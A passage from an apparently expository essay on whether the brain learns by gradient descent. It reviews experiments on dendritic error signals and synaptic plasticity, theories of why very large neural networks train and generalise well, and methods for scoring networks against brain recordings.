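To test whether mice need these signals, the experimenters used light to switch on inhibitory cells near the surface of the cortex, which quieten the upper dendrites, throughout training in a second set of mice (four, judging by the number of sessions). The difference between plus and minus neurons disappeared, and the mice did not learn. They succeeded in 51% of trials early in training and 56% late, neither of which is reliably better than chance. In the last six days they earned 1.9 rewards a minute, compared with 3.8 for the untreated mice.

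The middle version predicts this result, but besides removing a teaching signal, the treatment cut the rate of activity near the cell body by almost 80% in a separate comparison. The experimenters recalibrated the display to the lower activity, so the task was no harder, but nearly silent neurons may learn badly for many reasons. A cleaner test would block the dendritic signals for a moment at a time without changing the cell's output, or reverse the signals to see whether the mouse learned the wrong thing.

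None of this tests the strong version, because the neurons in the experiment were in effect an output layer. The computer connected them straight to the display, so whether each one should become more or less active depended only on its group. Under the strong version, a neuron one stage further back should become more active if it excites plus neurons and less active if it excites minus neurons. Testing that would require recording from such neurons and knowing what they connect to.

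The preprint contains one hint that the signals spread through the network according to its connections. Surrounding neurons whose activity rose and fell with that of the plus neurons had dendritic signals similar to theirs, and the same was true for the minus neurons. But neurons' activity can also rise and fall together because they share an input. Francioni and colleagues say further experiments are needed to find out whether each layer calculates its own errors or receives them from another layer. They also don't know whether the signals come from higher areas, neuromodulators or the local circuit.

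The task was also artificial and small. Node perturbation would be a workable way to learn with only ten neurons to adjust, so the mice's success doesn't show that a brain has a learning method that would work for billions of neurons.

But a signal for each neuron might be precise enough for such a method. In *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026) simulated neurons with branching dendrites, where in principle each branch needs its own error signal. A local learning rule scored 5 to 6 percentage points below backpropagation on handwritten digits and two similar tests when they restricted the feedback. A simple rule came close to backpropagation when each neuron received its own error.

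### Errors and corrections in the frontal cortex

Other recordings make it harder to interpret dendritic activity as error. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained 22 mice to lick one of two spouts depending on a sound. They then shifted both spouts to the right, which put the left spout in the tongue's old path to the right one. After the shift, a typical mouse aimed right but hit the left spout on 42% of right-cued trials, up from 6%. Over the following days, the mice learned to lick further to the right.

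The mouse corrected itself after some of these mistakes but not others, so the experimenters could separate a signal about the error from a signal about the correction. The upper dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the frontal cortex showed additional activity selectively when the mouse made a correction. A pure error signal should have appeared after both kinds of mistake. The dendritic activity may therefore have helped to steer the tongue rather than to train the neuron, although a correction contains information about how the movement should have gone. Scheib and colleagues recorded dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days, so they couldn't compare the two event by event as Francioni's group did.

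This fits an older objection, that the cortex uses context primarily to amplify selected signals, whereas backpropagation uses its backward signals only for learning. According to *Apical amplification*, a 2021 paper on the upper dendrites, there is ample evidence for this use of context, for example to amplify the signals that mark a figure against its background. The paper accepts that input to the upper dendrites also guides learning, but finds no evidence that this works like backpropagation. Some theorists have also moved away from errors with a direction. *Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons* (2025) models dendritic signals that have no sign. Such a signal could indicate that something unexpected had happened, but it would take further information to determine whether a synapse should strengthen or weaken.

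### Rising and falling activity in a brain slice

The scheme that Hinton began and O'Reilly developed predicts that a synapse will strengthen if activity rises between a prediction and its outcome, weaken if activity falls, and stay the same if activity is steady, however high. Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus (*Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, 2026).

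They recorded from one neuron at a time while stimulating the fibres that feed it at either 25 or 50 pulses a second. At the same time they injected a weaker or stronger current into the neuron itself. Each trial lasted 200 milliseconds, the length of O'Reilly's proposed cycle of prediction and outcome, and the level could change halfway through. After ten trials, with gaps of 400 milliseconds, they measured the neuron's response to a standard test pulse for up to 45 minutes. The rule they were testing is:

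change in synaptic strength = small constant × (input × output in the second half − input × output in the first half)

If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, going from low to high gives (2 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 3. The simplest Hebbian rule would add the two products instead of subtracting one from the other. The last column of the table gives the size of the response 30 to 35 minutes later, where 1 means no change, and its standard error.

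| Activity in the two halves | Rule being tested | Simple Hebbian sum | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The first two rows are the strongest part of the result, because synapses strengthened in one case and weakened in the other even though the total stimulation was the same. A rule based on total activity can't explain that. The evidence that steady activity does nothing is weaker, since each condition involved only 11 to 18 cells. On a Hebbian account, constant high activity should have produced the most strengthening. It didn't, but the difference between 1.42 and 1.09 is just under two standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance.

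The experimenters always raised or lowered the input and the receiving cell's activity together. Hinton's original rule, which multiplies the input by the change in the receiving cell alone, makes the same four predictions about direction. So does the model in *Learning cortical hierarchies with temporal Hebbian updates*, in which a synapse strengthens when the receiving cell's activity rises and weakens when it falls. The result therefore supports a family of theories. Jang and colleagues list the timing between the two cells as one of the open questions. The receiving cell often fired more slowly than intended, so its voltage may matter more than its spikes.

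The experimenters imposed both halves of each trial from outside on a slice of hippocampus, which makes no predictions and learns no task. This tests whether a synapse can respond to a change in activity, but not whether a cortex ever produces changes that represent errors. Jang and colleagues describe the work as "an important first step", which seems right. Their single experiment tested the least plausible part of the theory, that a synapse responds to the trend in its activity and ignores the level, and the results supported it.

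### O'Reilly's claim to the only sufficient theory

O'Reilly relied on this experiment when he claimed in June 2026 that his was the only sufficient theory of how the cortex learns. He sets one requirement for each of Marr's three levels. A sufficient theory has to approximate a general learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on circuits that neuroscientists have already established, and explain in chemical detail how synapses carry out this learning.

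He then rules out the rival theories. Hebbian learning has good chemical evidence but fails the first requirement, because it gives no reason to expect a deep network to improve. He argues that theories with separate error neurons fail the second because such densely connected tissue couldn't keep their signals apart.

O'Reilly's own theory is weakest on the third requirement, where he has a promising candidate for the chemistry but not the account his own standard calls for. He proposes that two enzymes, CaMKII and DAPK1, provide the synapse's fast and slow averages. Both respond to the same calcium signal, and they compete to strengthen or weaken the synapse. Experiments support the competition, but the difference in speed is a prediction. Jang and colleagues say that the molecular basis of their result is "yet to be determined".

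The standard is also questionable, because a theory can be complete at every level and still be wrong, and the correct theory may have gaps because nobody has done the experiments yet. O'Reilly himself says more extensive research is essential to decide between the possibilities.

The evidence from dendrites fits poorly with Hinton's theory, in which no neuron represents an error explicitly. Francioni and colleagues found information about success and failure in dendrites that they could not get from the cell body alone. O'Reilly's objection to separate pathways is also weaker when the separation is between two parts of one cell. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists several other ways in which models keep feedback from interfering with ordinary activity, including weak feedback connections and different timing for the two.

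Supporters of separate error neurons cite the recorded responses to mismatches. Jang and colleagues reply that ordinary adaptation, in which neurons respond less after sustained activity, could produce these responses without error neurons.

### Learning that spans several seconds

A stronger challenge comes from the hippocampus, the brain region that Jang and colleagues also used. In living animals, a neuron there can start to respond to a particular place after a single visit. The trigger is a plateau potential, a large and prolonged rise in voltage in the cell's dendrites, which strengthens synapses that were active within several seconds of it, even if they did not help make the cell fire. This is called behavioural-timescale plasticity. It takes effect after an average of 1.4 trials with natural inputs and 5.1 when experimenters induce it, according to *Metaplasticity and continual learning*.

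Hebb's rule can't account for this. The Transmitter's *Synaptic plasticity* describes a study of mice learning to navigate a virtual environment, in which hippocampal connections also changed in ways the rule did not explain.

The new mechanism's implications for gradients are less clear. The plateau depends on input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* treats the arrival of that input as random to a first approximation. If it is random, the input selects which cells will store a memory but carries no information about errors, and this kind of learning would fit only the weak version of the shared principle. Jang and colleagues point to evidence that the input can also reflect cues that predict reward, which would explain why so many hippocampal cells respond to rewarded places. The input would then be a teaching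 signal, though not necessarily a gradient.

O'Reilly answers that the brain has both kinds of learning. On his account, plateau potentials quickly retune the output cells of the hippocampus and cortex to whatever matters at the moment, and these changes mostly fade, while a slower process driven by prediction errors builds the features that the output cells draw on. This division of labour is sensible, and he cites recent studies of a similar fast mechanism in layer 5 of the cortex. However, *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* still lists whether the fast mechanism operates outside the hippocampus as an open question. Jang and colleagues also found their slow rule in the same type of cell where the fast one is best established, so O'Reilly has to suppose that the same neurons use both.

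Simulations give another reason to take the longer timescale seriously. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) simulated networks in which inputs, errors and weight changes all happen at once instead of in separate steps. A synapse changed correctly only when its input overlapped in time with the matching error, and learning was robust only if the window for plasticity was 10 to 100 times as long as the stimulus, or 0.3 to 3 seconds for a 30-millisecond stimulus. Most of this range is well above O'Reilly's 200 milliseconds, and much of it is close to the timescale of plateau potentials. But these networks sent errors as a separate signal, so the requirement may not apply to a scheme in which the error is a change in activity.

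### Target learning and feedback by cell type

The most direct claim that the brain does not use backpropagation comes from two conference abstracts. In target learning, feedback pushes a neuron towards its target activity, and its synapses then change so that a smaller push is needed next time.

de Haan (2024), in *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation*, and three co-authors built a model of a pyramidal neuron from known synaptic chemistry. The model predicted that input to the upper dendrite would both raise the cell's firing rate and guide changes at synapses lower down, and recordings from slices of mouse prefrontal cortex confirmed it. They then simulated networks of these neurons under each learning method. Target learning produced activity that matched recordings from a living cortex before and during spontaneous reactivations, and backpropagation did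 not. A second abstract, *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025), reports the same conclusion from recordings in the mouse visual cortex, though it says more cautiously that the activity "more closely matches" target learning.

The slice result is a problem for any literal version of backpropagation in the brain, in which feedback would change only the synapses and not the firing rate, but not for Hinton's and O'Reilly's schemes, which depend on feedback changing a neuron's activity. The comparison of whole networks is weaker evidence because it depends on how the modellers translated each algorithm into neurons. A different translation of backpropagation might have matched the recordings better. Francioni's results don't settle the question either. He and his colleagues think their data could be consistent with a form of target learning,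 since the dendrites seemed to contain both a target for the cell body and information about the error.

Ten days after O'Reilly's paper, Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed another theory of how errors get through several layers, in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*. In their theory, feedback from higher areas takes different routes through different types of cell, and together these routes control the balance of excitation and inhibition in a neuron's dendrites. That balance determines whether the neuron fires in bursts, and the bursts change its synapses. In simulations, networks with this arrangement learned demanding image-recognition and reward-based tasks without a separate learning phase.

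Greedy and colleagues say that the theory accounts for the neuron-specific errors in dendrites. The theory also predicts that inhibitory cells limit how many independent error signals an area can receive. The density of these cells varies across the cortex, so the limit should differ between areas. Repeating the experiment with plus and minus neurons in several areas, with more than two groups of neurons, might show whether it does.

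## Why very large networks train and generalise better than theory predicted

Hinton's own evidence that the brain follows a gradient came from artificial networks. Gradient descent from random weights works far better in large networks than most experts expected, in two ways. Training doesn't get stuck, so a large network reaches a low error on its training data, and a network with more weights than training examples still does well on new examples. These two results may have different causes, and they don't support Hinton's conclusion equally.

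### Why training doesn't get stuck

In linear regression the error surface is a single bowl, so gradient descent, which moves downhill, always leads to the bottom. A deep network's error surface has a vast number of valleys, ridges and plateaus. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that classical optimisation theory suggests gradient descent should get trapped in a valley where the error is still high.

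Very large networks train better than predicted partly because traps become rare when there are many dimensions. At a point where the error surface is level, it can curve up or down along each direction, and the point is a trap only if the surface curves up along all of them. If each direction were an independent coin toss, a level point would be a trap 1 time in 1,024 with 10 directions, and about 1 time in 10³⁰ with 100. Real directions aren't independent, but the calculation gives the right idea. Most level points in a large network are thought to be saddles, which still have a way down, and the noise from training on a few examples at a time helps the network find it.

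Spare weights also help networks train. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that simple paths connect the solutions a network reaches from different random starts, and that the training error stays close to zero all along these paths. Researchers once pictured these solutions as separate valleys. Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible error in certain overparameterised networks. But Lavie and colleagues note that deep networks often work well where the conditions of these proofs don't hold, so the proofs only partly explain why training works so well.

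### Networks that memorise random labels

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of generalisation, starts from capacity: how flexibly the functions a network can compute would fit arbitrary data. One measure is Rademacher complexity, R. Take n training inputs, give each a random label σ of +1 or −1, and find the function h in the network's repertoire that agrees with the labels best:

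R = average over random labels of [ largest value of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n ]

For functions that answer +1 or −1, a standard bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ training error + R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only about 0.005. If the repertoire contains a single function, R is zero, and the training error is a reliable guide to the error on new cases. If the repertoire can fit every possible labelling, R is 1. The bound on the error for new cases is then about 100% plus the training error, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

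In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks are in the second situation. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with random ones, using the same training settings. The table gives their results with the usual safeguards against memorising switched off. With the correct labels, all four networks classified 100% of the training pictures correctly.

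| Network | Weights | New pictures, correct labels | Training pictures, random labels | New pictures, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

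Gradient descent fitted the training pictures well with both real and random labels, and training on random labels took only slightly longer. But random labels contain no pattern that applies to new pictures, so accuracy on those fell to the 10% expected from guessing. Easy training therefore can't by itself explain good generalisation.

Capacity can't explain it either. All four networks can memorise nearly anything, so R is close to 1 for each, but on correctly labelled pictures the best network beat the worst by 35 percentage points. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a bigger network also learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labelling of n examples with d numbers each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 3,072 colour values, that is 103,072 weights,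 far fewer than any network in the table has.

Neither the limits of gradient descent nor regularisation rescues the classical account. Gradient descent could do so if it reached only a small, simple part of what a network could compute. But as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, gradient descent fitted the networks in these experiments to random labels, so the part it can reach isn't simple. Regularisation is the general name for techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Two of these raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they helped but were clearly not the main reason it generalised.

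None of this refutes the classical theory. Limited capacity is necessary to guarantee that a network will generalise whatever the source of the data. A network can do well on photographs without that guarantee, but the theory doesn't explain why it does.

### Fitting noise without doing harm

Statisticians used to treat a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign that a model would generalise poorly. A small regression shows why this is true of some models but not of larger ones.

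Suppose every rod in a factory is exactly 1 metre long, but a bad ruler gives 1.2 and 1.0 metres for the first two. A model predicts a new rod's length by adding a constant to a weighted sum of irrelevant details, such as the room temperature. The details are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all rods. The average squared error on new rods is then the squared error of the constant plus the sum of the squared weights.

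The temperature happened to be almost the same for both measurements, +0.1 and −0.1. To fit both exactly, a model with only a constant and a temperature weight must set the constant to 1.1 and the weight to 1. It then makes large errors when the temperature varies by normal amounts. If the model also includes a detail that was +1 for the first rod and −1 for the second, infinitely many settings of its three weights fit both measurements. The setting with the smallest sum of squares gives the new detail a weight of about 0.1 and temperature a weight of about 0.01, which add very little error.

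| Weights in the model | Error on the two measurements | Error on new rods |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predicts 0) | 1.22 | 1 |
| Constant only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Constant and temperature | 0 | 1.01 |
| One more detail (3 weights) | 0 | 0.020 |
| Ten more details (12 weights) | 0 | 0.011 |

As weights are added, the error on new rods falls, rises to a peak when there are just enough weights to fit the data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The last two rows also show benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise perfectly and still predicts well. With 12 weights, the model spreads the ruler's 0.1-metre discrepancies so thinly over the irrelevant details that they hardly affect a new prediction.

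Gradient descent finds this smallest solution even without an explicit penalty on large weights. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a sum of such multiples. Only one exact fit has this form, and it is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

But a preference for small weights helps only if the model's design lets the right explanation use small weights. Suppose we add humidity to the 12-weight model, and it happened to be +1 for both rods. Humidity now fits the data as well as the constant does, so the smallest solution splits the 1.1 between them, and the error on new rods rises to about 0.51. If the constant's input were 10 instead of 1, the constant would need a much smaller weight, humidity would get almost none, and the error would drop to about 0.01.

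Lavie and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted polynomials to noisy samples from three different functions. Standard scaling discourages the use of high powers, so gradient descent fits what it can with low powers and uses high ones for the rest. They had to choose the number of weights carefully if it was below the peak, but any number far above the peak worked.

Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to double descent in 2019, but Wilson traces it to at least 1989. It appears in linear models and random forests as well as deep networks. A larger model can therefore generalise better than a medium-sized one, provided that something in the model or its training favours good solutions among those that fit the data. Researchers disagree about what does this in deep networks.

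### Taking gradient descent away

The usual explanation is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it favours solutions that generalise although nobody designed it to. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys this belief. The rods are an example of such a bias, but it is harder to establish for deep networks.

A direct test is to train without gradient descent. In "guess and check", the experimenter repeatedly draws random weights until a set fits every training example. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues reported that this generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein later found problems with the comparison, and in their own experiments guess and check did worse. They could use no more than 32 training examples and two categories, because the chance of drawing weights that fit every example shrinks so fast as either number grows.

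Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, handled up to 600 examples in ten categories by borrowing a method from statistical physics. They used small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their program moved from one network to the next by flipping a few weights at a time, with a growing penalty on any combination of training and test accuracy it had often visited. They worked out how many networks have each combination from the penalties needed to make the program visit all combinations equally often. They could then calculate how well a typical network that fits all the training data does on new data, without having to find one by chance.

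The table below shows the results for handwritten digits with their basic network. The last column, which I calculated from their figures, compares how far each method scored above the 10% expected from guessing.

| Training digits | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent | Share of gradient descent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 38% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 77% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 83% |

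Gradient descent did better in every comparison, across two sets of images and three network designs, so its bias is real. But with more data, a method with no preference among the networks that fit achieved most of gradient descent's advantage over guessing. The gap between the two methods usually shrank as the data grew, but in a deeper network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 digits. These networks are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger ones.

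Theoretical work suggests that whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise depends on the network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which a chain of weight matrices has to fill in a larger matrix from partial measurements. They proved that, for certain kinds of unit, guess and check gets worse as the network becomes wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. With linear units, guess and check improves as the network becomes deeper, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout.

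### Why random weights tend to give simple functions

A method with no preferences can still generalise because drawing weights at random is very different from drawing functions at random. For example, a threshold unit with two on-or-off inputs has 27 possible settings if its two weights and its bias can each be −1, 0 or 1. Twelve settings make the unit always output 0, four make it always output 1, and the other eleven each compute a different function. More than half of all settings therefore give one of the two simplest functions.

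Large networks have the same tendency on a much greater scale. Pakman and colleagues summarise experiments by Valle-Pérez, Mingard and others, which found that the more complex a function was, the less likely random weights were to produce it, with the probability falling roughly exponentially. Mingard's group also found that networks generalised worse when the settings were changed to weaken this simplicity bias, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation.

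In October 2026, Madhow and Wang, in *Deep lifts* (2026), proved a general result about what they call "the dumbest optimizer". It picks weights uniformly at random from all those, within some range, that fit the training data. Suppose that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data. If the network actually used is W units wide and D layers deep, and there are n examples, then:

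chance of a wrong prediction ≲ (w × d × W × D) / n

This leaves out constants and logarithms. For a network with 2 layers of 10 units inside one with 10 layers of 1,000 units, the numerator is 200,000. The larger network has about 9 million weights, and classical capacity bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of weights.

The proof relies on the many ways a large network can reproduce a small one. A rectified linear unit with a sufficiently negative bias always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Switching off the spare units this way makes a large network compute the same function as a small one, and an enormous range of weight settings does this. Given enough training examples, settings that fit the training data but fail on new data take up much less of the space of possible weights. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a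 similar result in 2024 for noiseless data and weights limited to a fixed list of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights and wrong labels, but their error bound no longer shrinks to zero if a constant fraction of the labels are wrong.

Their theorem is consistent with the one about width, because their guarantee also gets weaker as W increases. It therefore explains why an oversized network does little harm, but not why larger networks so often do better. They acknowledge that the learning rule is unrealistic, since nobody could carry it out, but they use it to isolate what the architecture contributes.

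### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson argues that the old theory seems to fail only because people used the wrong part of it. Rademacher complexity charges a network for everything it could have learned. Another family of bounds, some of them decades old, charges it only for what it did learn. Before seeing the data, choose a prior P that gives each possible function h a share of the total probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

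error on new cases ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A convenient prior favours functions that fit in a small computer file. If a trained network compresses to C bits, ln(1/P) is at most about 0.69C + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has an error on new cases at most 8 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits, the limit rises to 26 points. PAC-Bayes bounds refine this by considering a range of similar networks instead of just one.

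These bounds pass the test that Rademacher complexity failed. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten categories contains all those labels, which take about 166,000 bits to write down. The margin is then above 100%, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. For correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, it does give one. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of weights, which is well above the error such networks achieve.

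Wilson calls his general principle a soft inductive bias, which allows every solution but penalises some more than others. A hard bias, such as the design of a convolutional network, rules some solutions out. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with each power of x. If the penalty doubles each time, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. The model fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but uses the high powers to fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with noisy CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that isn't a neural network.

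Wilson argues convincingly that double descent and benign overfitting aren't peculiar to deep networks. He thinks deep networks stand out more for learning their own features and for working on so many kinds of data with one design. His claim that the optimiser's bias is unlikely to matter much is less convincing. It relies on the 2022 guess-and-check results, but the later experiments support only his more cautious claim that networks can generalise respectably without that bias.

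A deeper objection, from Sterkenburg and colleagues, is that they know of no theorem showing that simple functions are more likely to be right. The newer explanations say that a network picks a simple individual function, whereas the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of functions and hold whatever the world is like. A function's simplicity also depends on the code used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. Compression bounds have the same problem, because they are tight only if functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code.

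I think both sides are right, because they answer different questions. Wilson's bounds explain why a network that has found a compressible fit can be trusted, but not why photographs and language have compressible fits in a code that suits neural networks. Wilson answers that networks and real-world data share a bias towards simplicity, which is a claim about the world and needs its own evidence. In the rod example, the same question is why the constant had the larger input.

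### Two theories from May 2026

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, divide the ways a network's outputs on the training set could change into a "signal channel", where training reduces the error, and a "reservoir", where it doesn't. They prove that error left in the reservoir can't affect any prediction on new data. Some noise does get into the signal channel, but it builds up more slowly than a real pattern does. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way at every step, so after 10,000 steps the total is 10,000 times the size of one push. Random pushes mostly cancel, so their total is only about 100 times the size of one.

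In one experiment, researchers used the changes in a network's outputs on training examples to predict the changes on test examples. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.991, even though the network's features had changed a great deal during training. Earlier theories of this kind mostly assumed that the features stay nearly fixed.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how many directions a layer's features effectively use. The usual formula for this effective dimension adds up λ/(λ + α) over all directions, where λ is how much the features vary along a direction and α sets what counts as small. With variations of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01 and α = 1, the four directions count as 2. Their bound on the gap between training and test error replaces the number of weights in each layer with its width times this dimension. A layer with 1,000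 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but if its input features use only 20 directions, it contributes (1,000 + 1,000) × 20 = 40,000. In their experiments this measure fell as networks got larger, so unlike Madhow and Wang's theorem, it can explain why larger networks generalise better.

Litman and Guo take as given the path that training took, and Li and Xu the features it produced. Neither theory fully explains why useful patterns end up in the signal channel or why features become so compressed. Li and Xu also leave open exactly when one can calculate their compressed bound from the training data alone. In October 2026, *Neural Expansion* still described the generalisation of overparameterised networks as one of the central open questions in deep learning theory.

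### What is left of Hinton's inference

Hinton's argument needs evidence that would be less likely if brains learned by some method other than gradient descent. People generalise well, which would be strong evidence that the brain uses gradient descent if no other method could make a huge network generalise. But if any method that fits the data would do, people would generalise either way, and their doing so would be almost no evidence of how they learn.

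The experimental results fall between these extremes. Gradient descent had an advantage in every case Pakman's group tested, so good generalisation is still some evidence for a gradient. But much of the generalisation came from the architecture, and a brain could get that part with a very different learning rule. The second surprise therefore supports Hinton less than it seemed to in 2019.

The work on generalisation doesn't change the first surprise, that gradient descent finds good weights in enormous networks. Guess and check is useful for theory because it leaves out the problem of finding weights that fit. A brain has to solve that problem, and random changes are too slow to train all of its synapses from scratch.

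Generalisation depends so much on the architecture that a brain that only roughly follows a gradient could still generalise well, which also makes the middle version of the shared principle somewhat more plausible. If generalisation depended instead on the exact path that gradient descent takes, a brain with a crude error signal might fit its experience and still generalise badly.

### A hundred thousand synapses for every second

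Hinton has long thought that brains are overparameterised too. The round figures he used to rule out testing synapses one at a time, 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ seconds of life, also mean that a person has 100,000 synapses for every second of life. Even with one labelled example a second, people would have far more synapses than examples. Hinton concluded that most learning must be unsupervised, because only the senses provide enough information to constrain that many synapses. The eyes alone send enough signals to do this in principle, but what we see usually changes little from one moment to the next, so much less of the information is new than the number of signals suggests.

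The ratio of connections to data should worry us less than it would have worried a classical statistician. Double descent shows that surplus connections can be harmless, or even helpful, if the learner has biases towards solutions that generalise, but it doesn't show that the brain has such biases. Evolution could have supplied some through genetic rules for wiring the brain.

Hinton has suggested that spikes help too, by acting like dropout, a regularisation technique he helped to invent. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, often half of them, each time the network sees an example. A unit then can't depend on particular other units, so it has to learn features that are useful in many combinations. Spikes add a similar kind of noise. Suppose a unit should send 0.6. With half the units dropped and the rest doubled to compensate, it sends either 1.2 or 0. A neuron that fires with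 probability 0.6 sends either 1 or 0. Both send 0.6 on average, with a variance of 0.36 for dropout and 0.24 for spikes.

The idea that spikes work like dropout would turn an apparent defect of neurons into an advantage, but it is an analogy and not an experimental finding. The random-label experiments also suggest dropout can't be the main explanation for generalisation. The ImageNet network still learned about 90% of its random labels with dropout and other regularisers on, and the CIFAR-10 networks generalised without dropout. If spikes do work like dropout, they probably improve generalisation a little in a brain that would generalise anyway.

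Language models have far more language to learn from, relative to their size, than brains do. Wilson notes that many of them aren't overparameterised. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than 200 for every weight. A generous estimate is that a child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13, or one for every million synapses. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, learned from about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 270,000 times as much language as the child hears.

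Children learn to speak from an amount of language that would be tiny for a current model. The comparison somewhat favours children, because they also see, touch and talk to people and have brains that evolution prepared for the job, while the models learn many more languages and far more facts. Any theory that brains and networks learn alike still has to account for this gap.

This doesn't mean that their learning rules are different. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a convolutional network and a fully connected one learned from the same 50,000 pictures by the same kind of gradient descent. The convolutional network got 86% of new pictures right and the fully connected one got 52%, because their architectures differed. A child's advantage could likewise come from better built-in preferences or richer experience, even if both the child and the network learn by following a gradient.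 Nobody has yet shown that better preferences can make up for a 270,000-fold difference in data.

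## Whether trained networks represent things as brains do

Researchers can also compare what learning has produced in brains and networks without knowing how either learned. If a network trained on photographs encodes them much as a monkey's visual cortex does, the two may have learned in the same way. Or they may have developed similar codes in different ways, because both had to recognise the same kinds of objects.

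### How to score a network against a brain

Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, and record the activity in both. No particular unit is matched to a particular neuron, so they fit a linear map, called an encoding model, that predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many units' activities. They fit the map on some of the pictures or sentences and test it on the rest.

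Suppose a network has two units, A and B. Three pictures give them activities of 0 and 0, 1 and 0, and 0 and 2, and a neuron responds to the same pictures with 2, 6 and 6 spikes. The map that fits is:

predicted spikes = 2 + 4A + 2B

The experimenter then tries it on four new pictures.

| New picture | A | B | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Boat | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
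| Chair | 2 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| Face | 2 | 3 | 16 | 12 |

The map correctly predicts more spikes for the chair and the face than for the dog and the boat, but it gets the order within each pair wrong. The correlation between the predicted and recorded numbers is 0.6, where 1 would be perfect.

Part of the shortfall arises because the neuron doesn't respond identically each time the same picture is shown. If its responses to two showings of the same pictures correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model of its average response could correlate with its responses to a single showing at only √0.64 = 0.8, a limit called the noise ceiling. Dividing the model's correlation of 0.6 by 0.8 gives a normalised score of 0.75. Some researchers square both numbers first and report the share of explainable variance that the model explains, which here is 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or 56%, so the same result can appear as 0.75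 in one paper and 56% in another.

### Vision in 2014 and language in 2021

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They recorded neural activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest area of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and at 128 sites in V4, which supplies much of IT's input.

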